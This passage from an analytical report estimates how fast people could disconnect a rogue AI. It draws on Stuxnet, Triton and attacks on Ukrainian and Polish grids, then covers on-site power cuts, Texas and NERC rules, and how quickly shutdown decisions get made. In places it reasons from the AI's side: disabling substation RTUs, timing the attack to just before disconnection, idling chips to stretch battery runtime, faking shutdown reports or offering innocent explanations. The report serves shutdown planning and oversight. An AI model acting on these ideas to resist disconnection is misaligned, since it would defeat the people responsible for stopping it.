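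Triton is also evidence for the opposite conclusion, because its builders failed twice after at least a year of development. They needed more time than they took, at least with their skills and methods, and the same may be true of the valve attack on Natanz if it did not work. A faster team might only have failed sooner. Failure would be a serious problem for a rogue AI, since a botched attempt could alert the people it was trying to stop. The June shutdown at Petro Rabigh did not alert anyone, but the attackers could hardly have counted on that.

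An attack tailored to one plant can also stop working if the plant changes. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over the years, and Langner says these changes would have made the valve attack useless. In the worst case, the program would have crashed and Iranian engineers would quickly have noticed. An AI that prepared an attack on a data center's power supply and then waited would have to keep checking that nobody had replaced or reconfigured the equipment, and each check would give someone another chance to notice the AI.

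Two cases are thin evidence, and researchers have already revised the dates for Stuxnet. In February 2011, the earliest Stuxnet sample known to Symantec was from June 2009. The later analysis of the valve version found a trace more than three and a half years older, and it reports that other versions exist which nobody has recovered. Such corrections lengthen the known preparation time, because investigators can find an older trace but can rarely prove that no work came before it.

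The two cases are also a biased sample, because both groups exposed their own attacks. Langner doubts that anyone would have found the valve attack without the careless version that followed it, and Triton was discovered because of its own faults. FireEye had never seen the Triton group's custom tools, although many were years old. Miller and colleagues found the same group at a second industrial site and think there is a good chance it was in others. Some undiscovered attempts may have taken longer than these two. Others may have been quick, crude and successful, but recorded as mechanical failures, as the first Triton shutdown was for two months.

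## The attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish power systems, 2015 to 2025

Attacks on power grids are more relevant to disconnecting a rogue AI than Stuxnet and Triton are, because grid attackers target breakers and the commands that open and close them. Investigators have published accounts of five such operations, four in Ukraine between 2015 and 2022 and one in Poland in December 2025. Preparing the first may have taken nine months, but the attackers at one of the Polish plants stopped a turbine 11 days after they started exploring the plant's systems.

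### December 2015: three distribution companies

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, opened breakers at dozens of substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. This was the first blackout publicly acknowledged to have been caused by a cyberattack, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the center through which North American electricity companies share threat warnings.

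The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier, using emailed Word and Excel files that installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The emails were part of a wider campaign against many Ukrainian organizations in the spring of 2015. E-ISAC and SANS date the start of the operation to March, nine months before the blackout, but say only that the attackers appear to have had access for more than six months. The attackers stole passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control systems. Press reports suggest that nobody was monitoring the control networks for intruders.

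Even six months could overstate the preparation time (P). E-ISAC and SANS don't know whether the attackers already wanted to cause a blackout when they sent the emails, or had the idea only after seeing which companies they had got into. If they had the idea later, they started work on the attack itself some time after the break-in.

The three companies used three different systems to manage their grids, so the attackers still had to learn how to operate each one. They also wrote corrupted firmware (a device's built-in software) for the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. The last step required no special software, because the attackers opened the breakers from the operators' own screens.

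### How the Ukrainian companies restored power

The attackers also tried to stop the companies from closing the breakers again. They locked operators out of their workstations and loaded the corrupted firmware onto the converters, so even an operator who got back into a workstation couldn't have sent a command to the substation. They erased computers. At one or more companies, they had scheduled the UPS to switch off so that the blackout would reach the company's own buildings or server rooms. Thousands of phone calls tied up a call center. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, US officials who interviewed the companies' staff concluded that the attackers had sabotaged the computers, converters and UPS to hinder restoration.

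All this disabled remote control, but the breakers still worked. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, reported that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 substations across all three companies, but consider that figure too low. Remote control took much longer to recover. When CISA published its alert two months later, all three companies were still operating under constraints.

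The Ukrainian blackout is the closest evidence on whether an intruder can keep operators from working their breakers. The intruders blocked operators from working the breakers from the control room, but not at the substations. If the same happened at a data center, the disconnection time (E) would include getting people to the right breakers. In Ukraine that took at most about three hours for 30 substations at one company. A data center has far fewer supply points, so a crew that knew where to go would probably need less time.

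This comparison calls for caution. The crews in Ukraine were closing breakers, whereas people disconnecting a data center would be opening them and might also have to stop backup power. The accounts by CISA and by E-ISAC and SANS don't give the number of people the companies sent out or how far they traveled, so it is hard to apply the three hours to a utility with fewer field staff. Manual operation also requires a working breaker. E-ISAC and SANS warn that later attackers might interfere directly with the controllers and protective equipment and cause physical damage, in which case crews would have to do more than operate breakers by hand.

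Utilities can prepare for losing remote control. E-ISAC and SANS advise them to be ready to cut off sections of their control network and rely on manual operation alone. CISA recommends contingency plans for safely shutting down a process while the control system is being used against its owners. A utility with such a plan could send a crew to the data center's substation as soon as it suspected an intruder, without waiting to see whether its remote commands worked.

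### December 2016: Industroyer

The next attack hit Ukrenergo, which runs Ukraine's transmission grid. At 23:53 on 17 December 2016, one of its substations lost power, blacking out the area it served. According to conference slides published by Virus Bulletin (2018), the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. It had only one substation to deal with, which may be why it responded faster than the companies attacked in 2015, but the slides don't give the time when restoration ended.

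In 2015 the attackers opened the breakers one after another from operators' screens. For the 2016 attack, they had malware that could send commands to grid equipment by itself. ESET named it Industroyer, and Dragos called it CrashOverride. The slides describe it as the first publicly known malware to target grid operations. Its makers designed it to hinder recovery as well as cause the outage.

How long the attackers took to prepare is unknown. According to Virus Bulletin's slides, published accounts had left critical questions unanswered, including how the attackers got into the control network. Ukrenergo noticed the outage at once, but other utilities had no public description of the malware for almost six months, until ESET and Dragos published their analyses in June 2017. The US government alerted American companies in US-CERT's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017).

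### April 2022: Industroyer2

In April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to use a new version of Industroyer against a Ukrainian energy company, with the destructive part set to run on 8 April. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) attributes the attempt with high confidence to Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. *INDUSTROYER2 malware used against Ukrainian energy supplier*, a summary by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), reports that the attackers wrote the new version for this one target. They also deployed a wiper, a program that destroys data, to keep the operators from regaining control.

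Ukrainian officials said that defenders prevented any outage. But the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* notes that, according to leaked government documents, the attackers briefly shut down nine substations. Defenders had found the attack by 12 April, when officials and ESET announced it. If the leaked documents are right, defenders found it too late to prevent every effect, but early enough to prevent a blackout that could have cut power to more than two million people.

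The attackers got into the company's network no later than February, according to an advisory from Ukraine's computer emergency team reported by Candid.Technology. That was at least 39 days before the planned shutdown. The often-quoted figure of two weeks is about how long before the planned attack they compiled Industroyer2. ESET infers that they had been planning the attack for at least that long.

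Two weeks is therefore a minimum for the last stage of the work. Industroyer2 is still a clear case of attackers adapting old malware to a new target, which should be quicker than writing it from scratch. Nobody has published when the attackers began the adaptation, so it is unclear how much time they saved.

### October 2022: the tools already in the control system

Six months later, Sandworm caused an outage in Ukraine without any specialized grid malware. Mandiant investigated the outage and described it in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). The victim was running an outdated version of its SCADA software that accepted written commands by default. The attackers put a few small files on the system and ran them with a program that came with the software. The investigators couldn't recover the commands,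 but believe they were instructions to open the substations' breakers.

The attackers were inside the victim's network by June 2022, and possibly earlier. They may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months before the outage on 10 October. Proska and colleagues compared the date of first access to the SCADA system with the date on one of the attackers' files, 23 September, and concluded that the attackers may have developed the control-system part of the attack "in as little as two months".

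The two-month estimate is cautious and based on little evidence. The dated file only started another file, and the file that probably held the commands is lost, so the attackers could have written the commands before or after 23 September. The estimate also leaves out the time they spent getting from the office network to the SCADA system. The attack took three to four months to prepare, counting from the first trace in June.

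Even so, this was much faster than the attack of 2015, and the investigators report no use of AI. Proska and colleagues think the attackers saved time and resources by using software that was already installed. Sandworm had also been active since at least 2009 and had spent much of the previous decade attacking Ukrainian targets, so a less experienced group might have needed longer than Sandworm's two months.

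The attackers also did less in October 2022 than in the earlier attacks. In 2015 and 2016 they had disabled backup power, ruined converters, wiped control computers and attacked a protective relay. In 2022 they only sent commands to the control system, and they used their wiper two days later, only on the office network. Proska and colleagues relate this to the faster pace of operations in wartime. The attackers made no reported attempt in 2022 to stop operators from controlling the breakers, which a rogue AI would need to do.

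The attackers may not have used the attack as soon as it was ready. The outage came 17 days after the date on the file, at the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Proska and colleagues suspect that the attackers were waiting for the right moment, but lack the evidence to link the outage to the strikes. They don't say how large the outage was or how long it took to restore power. Nobody is known to have noticed the intruders before the outage.

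### December 2025: Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. A month later CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, which covers all of these except the smaller heat and power plant. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB. ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

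At the wind and solar farms, the attackers targeted the substations that connect each farm to the grid. They got in through internet-facing firewalls, used default passwords to reach the RTUs and made them unusable, in most cases by loading corrupted firmware. They worked through each site's devices in numerical order of network address, so CERT Polska thinks they had at least partly automated the attack. The earliest dated trace of them is from 8 December, three weeks before the attack, but they may have got in much earlier, because they reset the firewalls afterwards and destroyed most of the logs.

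The larger heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had shown signs of an intruder since March. Security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords that year. CERT Polska can't fully confirm that the same attackers came back in December, but if they did, they had been preparing for nine months. On 29 December the attackers tried to wipe the plant's computers. The security software blocked the wiper after it had started on more than 100 machines, and blocked a slightly altered version the same day, but the attackers overwrote parts of some server disks by another method.

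CERT Polska found one possible sign that the attackers used AI. A function in the wiper they used against the manufacturing company has odd comments and a style unlike the rest of the code, and the investigators think a language model probably wrote it. The function seems to have been meant to destroy files quickly, but it was slower than overwriting them completely.

### Eleven days at the smaller heat plant

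The attack on the smaller plant took much longer to identify. At about 7:00 a.m. on 29 December, a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down at a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew about the other attacks that day. Working out what had happened took more than three months, according to its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

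The attackers had reached the heat plant through a wind farm. The wind farm's substation had a cellular router that communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network, and the heat plant had a controller on the same network. On 18 December they began scanning the network and found the controller, which still had its default password. From there they entered the plant's control network and explored it until 25 December. They failed to get into the firewall and two other computers, but connected to three of the controllers that ran the plant.

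On 29 December the attackers stopped these controllers and set new passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. The staff started recovery work at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, and the attackers stayed until about 10:10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The turbine was out of service only briefly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

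The attack on the heat plant took 11 days, from the first scan to the shutdown. The attackers must have spent some time getting into the wind farm first, but CERT Polska doesn't know how long. They had broken into it as part of another operation, so attacking the heat plant took little extra time. For an attacker who already has access to many networks, 11 days may be a better estimate of the time needed to attack one more target than the months it took to get the first access.

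The attack was also crude. The attackers failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, probably because they hadn't studied them closely enough, and the effects they did cause were brief. A brief effect might be enough for a rogue AI facing disconnection, if it came at the right moment. But the AI would still have to deal with staff. In this case, they began to undo the damage within half an hour, without knowing that there had been an attack.

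### Losing remote control without losing supply

The attackers destroyed the remote terminal units (RTUs), so the operators could no longer control the wind and solar farms. The farms kept supplying electricity throughout the attack because the current doesn't pass through the RTUs.

The attackers may have hoped for a greater effect. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but its analysis found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped.

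For a rogue AI, however, this would have been close to the ideal result. If the breakers feeding its data center were closed and the RTU stopped working, the machines would keep running and the utility could not cut their power remotely. The Polish attack is evidence that attackers can disable RTUs at many sites on the same day with simple methods if the owners have left default passwords in place. Wind farm substations are often unstaffed, so a utility that lost remote control of one would have to send someone to open the breaker by hand.

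The utility might not need to go to that substation, because it could open a breaker further up the line. The Polish attackers cut off the farms from the grid operators but are not reported to have taken over the operators' control systems. The operators require wind and solar farms to communicate with them through a restricted type of connection, which CERT Polska says makes it harder to attack the operators from a farm. The route to the smaller heat plant shows that such separation can have gaps.

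Disabling an RTU also cuts the grid operator's contact with the site, which the operator would notice. An AI would therefore want to delay this attack until someone was about to disconnect it.

### Preparation times compared

The premise that attacks on industrial control systems take months or years holds for the 2015 attack in Ukraine, and for the one in October 2022 if the time in the office network counts. It doesn't hold for the smaller Polish plant, where the attackers spent 11 days, unless they needed months to get into the wind farm. Preparation times also show no steady decline over the decade, since the attackers may have spent nine months on the larger Polish plant, as long as the 2015 attackers spent on the Ukrainian companies.

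The faster attacks had simpler aims and easier targets. In October 2022 the attackers exploited outdated software, and in Poland they used default passwords. Neither attack was carefully designed to damage a machine, as Stuxnet was. The security of the particular data center and utility may therefore affect P as much as the attacker's skill does.

There is no report that anyone recognized an intruder in these grid operations before the attack took effect, except in April 2022 and at the larger Polish plant. In the table, preparation time runs from the earliest known trace of the attackers until the attack was ready, or until the attack itself if the date it was ready is unknown.

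| Attack | Preparation time | Noticed before the effect? | Result | Manual operation possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | At least two years for the valve version, or over three and a half if only the rotor version worked | No | Probably damaged centrifuges, number uncertain | Unknown; false readings hid the need for it |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | At least a year, possibly unfinished | Before any physical damage, but only after two shutdowns | Plant shut down twice | Unknown; the safety system stopped the plant by itself |
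| Ukraine, December 2015 | Six to nine months | No | About 225,000 customers without power for several hours | Yes |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Unknown | Not reported | One substation's area lost power | Yes; restoration began within 30 minutes |
| Ukraine, April 2022 | At least 39 days | Yes, at least in part | No outage according to officials; nine substations briefly shut down according to leaked documents | Unknown |
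| Ukraine, October 2022 | Three to four months or more, with about two on the control-system part | Not reported | Outage of unknown size | Unknown |
| Poland, wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks | Not reported | Remote control lost at 30 or more sites; generation continued | Unknown |
| Poland, larger heat plant, 2025 | Nine months, if the same attackers returned | Warning signs months earlier; software blocked the wiper as it ran | Some data destroyed, no reported outage | Not needed |
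| Poland, smaller heat plant, 2025 | 11 days, not counting entry to the wind farm | No | Turbine briefly stopped; customers kept heat and power | Unknown; staff restored the controllers from backups |

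## How fast a data center can be disconnected

People could disconnect a data center by stopping the software, cutting the network connections, pressing an emergency power-off button, opening the switchgear on site, or asking the utility to open a breaker at the substation. They wouldn't have to rely on operating breakers by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did. The disconnection time (E) depends on which method they choose and on whether the site has its own batteries and generators.

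### Stopping the software and cutting the network

The simplest way to stop an AI is to end the programs that run it. The AI company's engineers can do this from their desks, and a hosting company can shut down the machines it rents out. Companies start and stop jobs on large clusters every day, so this probably takes seconds or minutes, but that estimate is inferred from routine use, not measured in an emergency. Backup power makes no difference, because ending the programs doesn't require cutting power to the machines.

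The weakness of this method is that the command passes through management software, which a rogue AI might have altered. The software could then report that the programs had ended when they hadn't. Staff could check the report against the site's power meters, because busy AI chips draw much more power than idle ones.

Cutting the network leaves the AI running but unable to reach anything outside the data center. Engineers at the AI company or the data center can disable the connections by command, probably within minutes, or unplug the cables, which works even if an intruder controls the routers. A large site usually has several fiber routes, so the engineers need a complete list of connections. The list should include the minor ones that vendors use for maintenance, since the attackers in the Polish case got into the smaller heat plant through a cellular router at a wind farm.

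Once an AI loses its outside connections, it can no longer send commands to a utility's breakers. But malware it had already planted at the utility could still run on a timer, as Industroyer2 was meant to in April 2022. The AI might still reach the data center's own power and cooling controls if they share a network with the servers.

### Cutting the power on site

Many server halls have an emergency power-off, a button for use in a fire or when someone is being electrocuted. It trips the breakers that feed the room, including those between the UPS and the servers, so the machines stop almost at once. A dedicated circuit usually connects the button to the breakers, so it works without the control network. Someone has to press it in person, and most of the delay is the time it takes them to reach it.

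The button typically covers only one room, and a large site has many rooms. Some operators don't have a button because an accidental press causes an expensive outage. At sites with batteries in the racks, the button must also disconnect those batteries, or the servers will keep running.

Electricians can also open the site's switchgear. Because the generators start when the grid supply disappears, the electricians need to disable them first, then open the main breakers, and then the breakers on the UPS output. They can do all this by hand, without the control network. At a staffed site this might take up to an hour, depending on the number of buildings and whether the staff have practiced it.

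If they can't reach the UPS, they can wait for its batteries to run down. This would take no more than 15 minutes at most sites, going by the runtimes that Meier and colleagues report. Those runtimes are design values for servers under normal load. An AI that idled most of its chips would drain the batteries more slowly, and at a tenth of the usual load a five-minute battery might last most of an hour.

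Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes this type of UPS, in which the flywheel supplies power for the short time a diesel engine needs to start. To cut all power to such a site, someone would have to stop the engine.

### Opening the utility's breaker

The utility can cut off a data center without entering the building, and this is the only method of disconnection whose speed has been measured well. In July 2024, protective equipment in Virginia disconnected a faulty transmission line six times in a row, in 42 to 66 milliseconds each time. Two years later, another line failed in the same region. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings from the utility, Dominion Energy, that its equipment cleared each fault in two to three cycles of the alternating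 current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds.

These times are for relays acting on their own. When a person gives the order, the control room also has to confirm it, find the right breaker and send the command, which probably takes minutes. If the data center has more than one supply line, the operator must disconnect them all. If the control network is down, a crew has to drive to the substation.

None of this stops a data center that has working backup power, as the Virginia events showed on a large scale.

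### The Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning surges failed and caused a short circuit. The line's breakers opened and then closed again automatically, in case the fault had cleared. This happened three times at each end, so the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. In that time, about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centers.

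According to NERC, most of the sustained drop, about 1,260 megawatts, came at the third dip, roughly 16 seconds after the first, when the data centers' own dip-counting controls switched them to backup power. The utility had not disconnected any of them. Sites with these controls stay on backup power until someone switches them back by hand, which took hours in this case.

The servers almost certainly kept running, so the event is a poor example of a fast disconnection. NERC's review doesn't specify whether any servers stopped, but it draws on discussions with the owners, who described switching to backup power, and it mentions no computing outage.

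The event of 22 July 2026 was more than twice as large. About 3,800 megawatts of data center demand moved to backup generation in two waves. The second wave came 91 seconds after the line first opened. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and several neighboring states, said this was the largest such event it had experienced.

An AI training center without backup power would have stopped if it had lost its grid supply in the same way. Other sites generate their own electricity. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, describes a complex in Armstrong County, Texas, that includes 933 megawatts of gas turbines under construction that will not connect to the grid. A utility could not cut power to machines that run only on those turbines, so someone would have to shut down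 the turbines or open the breakers on site.

In the table, only the times for automatic trips were measured during disconnections. The time for manually operating a substation breaker comes from Ukrainian crews who were closing breakers rather than opening them. The other times are estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Cut | Who acts | Time after the order | Works without the control network? | Stops machines with backup power? |
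|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the software | AI company or hosting company | Seconds to minutes | Yes, but needs working management software | Stops the AI; machines stay on |
| Cutting the network | AI company or data center operator | Minutes | Yes, by unplugging cables | No, but isolates them |
| Emergency power-off | Anyone at the button | Seconds for each room, plus the time to get there | Usually | Yes, if it also disconnects any rack batteries |
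| On-site switchgear | Data center electricians | Up to about an hour for the full sequence | Yes, by hand | Yes, once they have isolated generators and batteries |
| Substation breaker | Utility | Under 0.1 seconds for an automatic trip; minutes for an ordered one; possibly hours by hand | Only if a crew goes to the substation | No |

### The Texas rules on disconnecting large loads

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called SB 6, requires utilities to be able to cut off large users of electricity. It concerns power shortages and does not mention rogue AI. If supply falls so low that utilities must cut off paying customers, the law is meant to ensure that large sites are among them. Utility Dive reports the view that this could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of households without power while nearby industrial sites kept running.

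The law requires each utility to have a procedure for reducing or cutting off these customers' power, and to install any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The requirement covers sites connected after 2025, with exceptions for some critical industry and natural gas facilities. The section on shutoff equipment applies to customers supplied at transmission voltage and gives no minimum size. Utility Dive reports a threshold of 75 megawatts, which the law uses for its general connection standards and a voluntary program. The largest AI sites meet both tests, so the difference hardly matters for them.

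The law would not necessarily stop an AI. In a shortage, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can have utilities require large customers with substantial backup generation either to start their generators or to reduce their demand. A data center could therefore comply by switching to its generators, which would relieve the grid but leave the AI running.

The strictest time limit applies to data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. The Public Utility Commission of Texas requires these sites to be able to curtail fully within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction from the grid operator, ERCOT. In July 2026 the commission applied this limit to a planned 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm, which the company Crusoe had proposed to develop with Google. The commission's order allows for "physical breaker disconnection if necessary", according to Construction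 Dive. The commission also asked ERCOT to give an hour's warning when practicable.

Crusoe argued that a 30-minute shutdown could damage servers and lose data. White & Case explain that the commission treated this as a commercial risk the developer had accepted in return for a faster connection. The owner of the machines might raise the same objection to an emergency shutdown of an AI, and the Texas order is a precedent for overruling it, at least when the grid is at risk.

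The 30-minute limit applies to a site that was still being planned, so it does not show how long a real disconnection takes. It leaves time for an orderly shutdown, and a team willing to lose data could probably cut the supply sooner. But the order requires only disconnection from the grid. White & Case suggest that such rules could encourage developers to build long-duration batteries or private grids, which would make the machines harder to stop from outside.

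Texas was still changing its rules for data centers in the autumn of 2026. In July the state's Public Utility Commission approved "ride-through" rules, which concern how data centers stay connected during brief disturbances (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). In August the governor ordered a pause on new data center connections while the state audited the projects waiting to join the grid. In September the commission adopted new connection standards for large loads, dropping a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and giving developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

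### NERC's alert and the missing test

NERC published an alert about data centers and similar loads on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large customers had been cutting their demand within seconds, leaving grid operators little or no time to react. An earlier alert had found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such customers.

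The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions, most of them about predicting and recording how data centers behave. Two would also help people disconnect a rogue AI. Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centers and send them instructions by voice, SCADA or other means. A phone call would still work if an intruder had disabled the control network, provided both sides had already agreed how to confirm the caller's identity.

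The other useful action is to test the equipment before a data center connects. The owner of the transmission line should check with the customer that the breakers, protective circuits and SCADA signals work. Where possible, they should also test the site at full load with its computers running. These tests could reveal, before an emergency, that a breaker doesn't respond to remote commands.

Grid companies had to report to NERC on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. Binding rules may follow. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the American transmission system, ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for these loads by the end of the year. Under a draft that Wharton presented in August, NERC would register the owners and operators of data centers that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100,000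 volts or more.

Even a site that passed all of NERC's tests might never have practiced a complete shutdown. Data center operators test whether the servers stay on when the grid supply fails. To measure E, they would have to cut off the grid supply, generators and batteries of a working AI site and time how long the last server took to stop. Neither NERC's alert nor White & Case's account of the Texas order reports such a test. An operator could run one on a single server hall at modest cost, especially during a planned maintenance outage, and repeat it with the control network switched off.

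### Disconnecting many sites at once

Shutting down an AI that runs in several data centers could disturb the grid. When a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, so frequency and voltage rise. If they rise too far, they can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

On the available evidence, neither Virginia event came close to a blackout. NERC's review of the 2024 event found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, although Data Center Dynamics headlined its article *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and settled in about four minutes. In the 2026 event, it peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability.

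The 2026 loss equaled the full demand of three to seven of the largest AI sites, at 500 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts each, and PJM handled it without warning. A planned shutdown of a few sites should be easier to manage than either accident if the authorities warned grid operators, who could then turn down power plants first and disconnect the sites one after another.

The same loss would be harder to absorb on a smaller grid. PJM was supplying almost 100,000 megawatts at the time, so it lost less than 4 percent of its demand. Disconnections can also spread locally. In 2026 the first wave raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to switch to backup power. If a utility abruptly cut off one AI site, nearby data centers might also switch to backup, and the operator would have to balance the grid while many more sites disconnected than the utility intended.

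## How long people take to order a shutdown

Breakers and power-off buttons work in seconds, but only after someone with authority decides to use them. The best evidence on this decision time (D) comes from two emergencies in 2021, when operators stopped a major fuel pipeline and cut power to millions of Texans. The evidence for a rogue AI is weaker and consists of company rules, written plans and role-playing exercises.

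### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5:00 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network, where a criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted the computers. The employee told the supervisor of the control center, who ordered the whole pipeline to stop. According to the *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), which the company's chief executive gave to a House committee, staff began the shutdown at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed.

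The response took about 70 minutes. Blount did not say when the order was given, so the time to order the shutdown (D) was at most about 55 minutes and may have been much shorter. In an interview published by GBH (2021), he said the supervisor decided immediately. If so, most of the 55 minutes went into preparing the shutdown, which counts toward the disconnection time (E).

The supervisor could order the shutdown without permission because everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the operators in the field, has "stop work authority", the right to halt operations they believe are unsafe. The supervisor gave the order before the company knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. Blount told the committee that stopping everything was the surest way to keep the malware out of the network that runs the pipeline.

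Colonial took much longer to decide what to do about the ransom. Blount made that decision himself and described it in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The company hired lawyers and negotiators, who checked repeatedly whether DarkSide was under US sanctions. It decided to negotiate that evening, more than half a day after finding the note, and paid the next day. The shutdown decision was faster partly because a company can restart a pipeline but can't count on getting a ransom back, though it was also a decision that a supervisor could make alone.

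The company made the decision quickly, but it had been slow to notice the attack. Utility Dive reported that the earliest sign of the intruders was a login on 29 April, eight days before the note. Staff discovered the attack because the attackers announced it, which a rogue AI would have no reason to do unless it wanted to make a threat.

### Texas, February 2021

In the early hours of 15 February 2021, extreme cold was shutting down power plants across Texas, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, lost 15,000 megawatts of generation in five hours. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, more plants disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can lose power. To prevent this, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off some customers, a measure called load shedding.

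FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), a presentation by the staff of the federal energy regulator, reports that ERCOT ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts at 1:20 a.m. ERCOT had raised the total to 10,000 megawatts by 4:30 a.m. and to 20,000 by 7 p.m. Those 20,000 megawatts equal the full demand of 13 to 40 of the largest AI sites, so a grid operator can order far more load disconnected in a day than shutting down a few data centers would require.

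The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 for four minutes and 23 seconds, according to S&P Global (2021). After nine minutes below that level, more plants would have disconnected and the whole system might have shut down. Neither account says how long the operators spent on any single order, but at the worst moment they can't have had more than a few minutes.

Utilities could act on the orders quickly because they had already planned which circuits to cut and which critical customers to spare. But most of the natural gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers, so the cuts reduced the supply of gas to power plants, though nobody knows by how much.

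The plans were also too small for the emergency. Utilities normally rotate load shedding so that no neighborhood is without power for long. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* found that the cuts were too large and lasted too long to rotate easily. ERCOT ordered more than twice as much load shedding as in a similar emergency in 2011 and had to continue it for nearly three days. Anyone planning to shut down AI data centers would face the same two problems. They would need an accurate list of the hospitals and other services that depend on each site, and a plan that still works if there are many more sites than they expected.

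### Why both decisions were fast

In both emergencies, one organization could act without asking anyone else. Colonial ran its own pipeline, and ERCOT could give orders to the utilities. A rogue AI might run in several companies' data centers in several countries, and then no single organization could order them all to shut down.

Both organizations also had a procedure ready. Colonial had no dedicated plan for ransomware, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*, but its staff applied a general rule that anyone who sees a danger should stop the pipeline. This is encouraging for AI companies, which can't foresee every way a model might misbehave but can give their staff a similar right to stop it.

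The danger was also easy to recognize. Colonial's staff had a ransom note, and ERCOT's operators could see the grid's frequency and knew roughly how low it could go. For AI loss of control incidents, however, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. The first evidence of a rogue AI might be odd entries in a log, and engineers could spend hours or days disagreeing about what they mean.

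The Texas operators also knew what would happen if they waited. When operators suspect an AI, it is unclear how much harm another hour's delay would do, so it is tempting to keep investigating. The AI might encourage this by offering an innocent explanation or altering the evidence. Operators in Texas and at Colonial did not face this kind of deception, because the Texas emergency was caused by cold weather and DarkSide wanted Colonial to know about the attack.

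### Shutdown rules at AI companies

AI companies can probably decide fastest, because they see the first warnings and control the software. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent to pause its activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

If staff follow this rule, D is at most about half an hour from the alert. The agent's activity stops by default, so staff who are unsure pause it instead of investigating longer. Colonial's supervisor followed the same logic. But the deadline gives staff a reason to dismiss an alert quickly, especially if most earlier ones were false. The rule covers pausing the AI's activity but not cutting its power. If the AI had tampered with the software that carries out the pause, someone would have to decide separately to shut down the machines, and the 30-minute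 limit might not apply to that decision.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has concentrated on testing whether its monitoring can detect sabotage. The monitoring can flag suspicious behavior, delay risky actions and alert staff. In a company test, it missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A deadline for responding to alerts would not help with attacks that trigger no alert.

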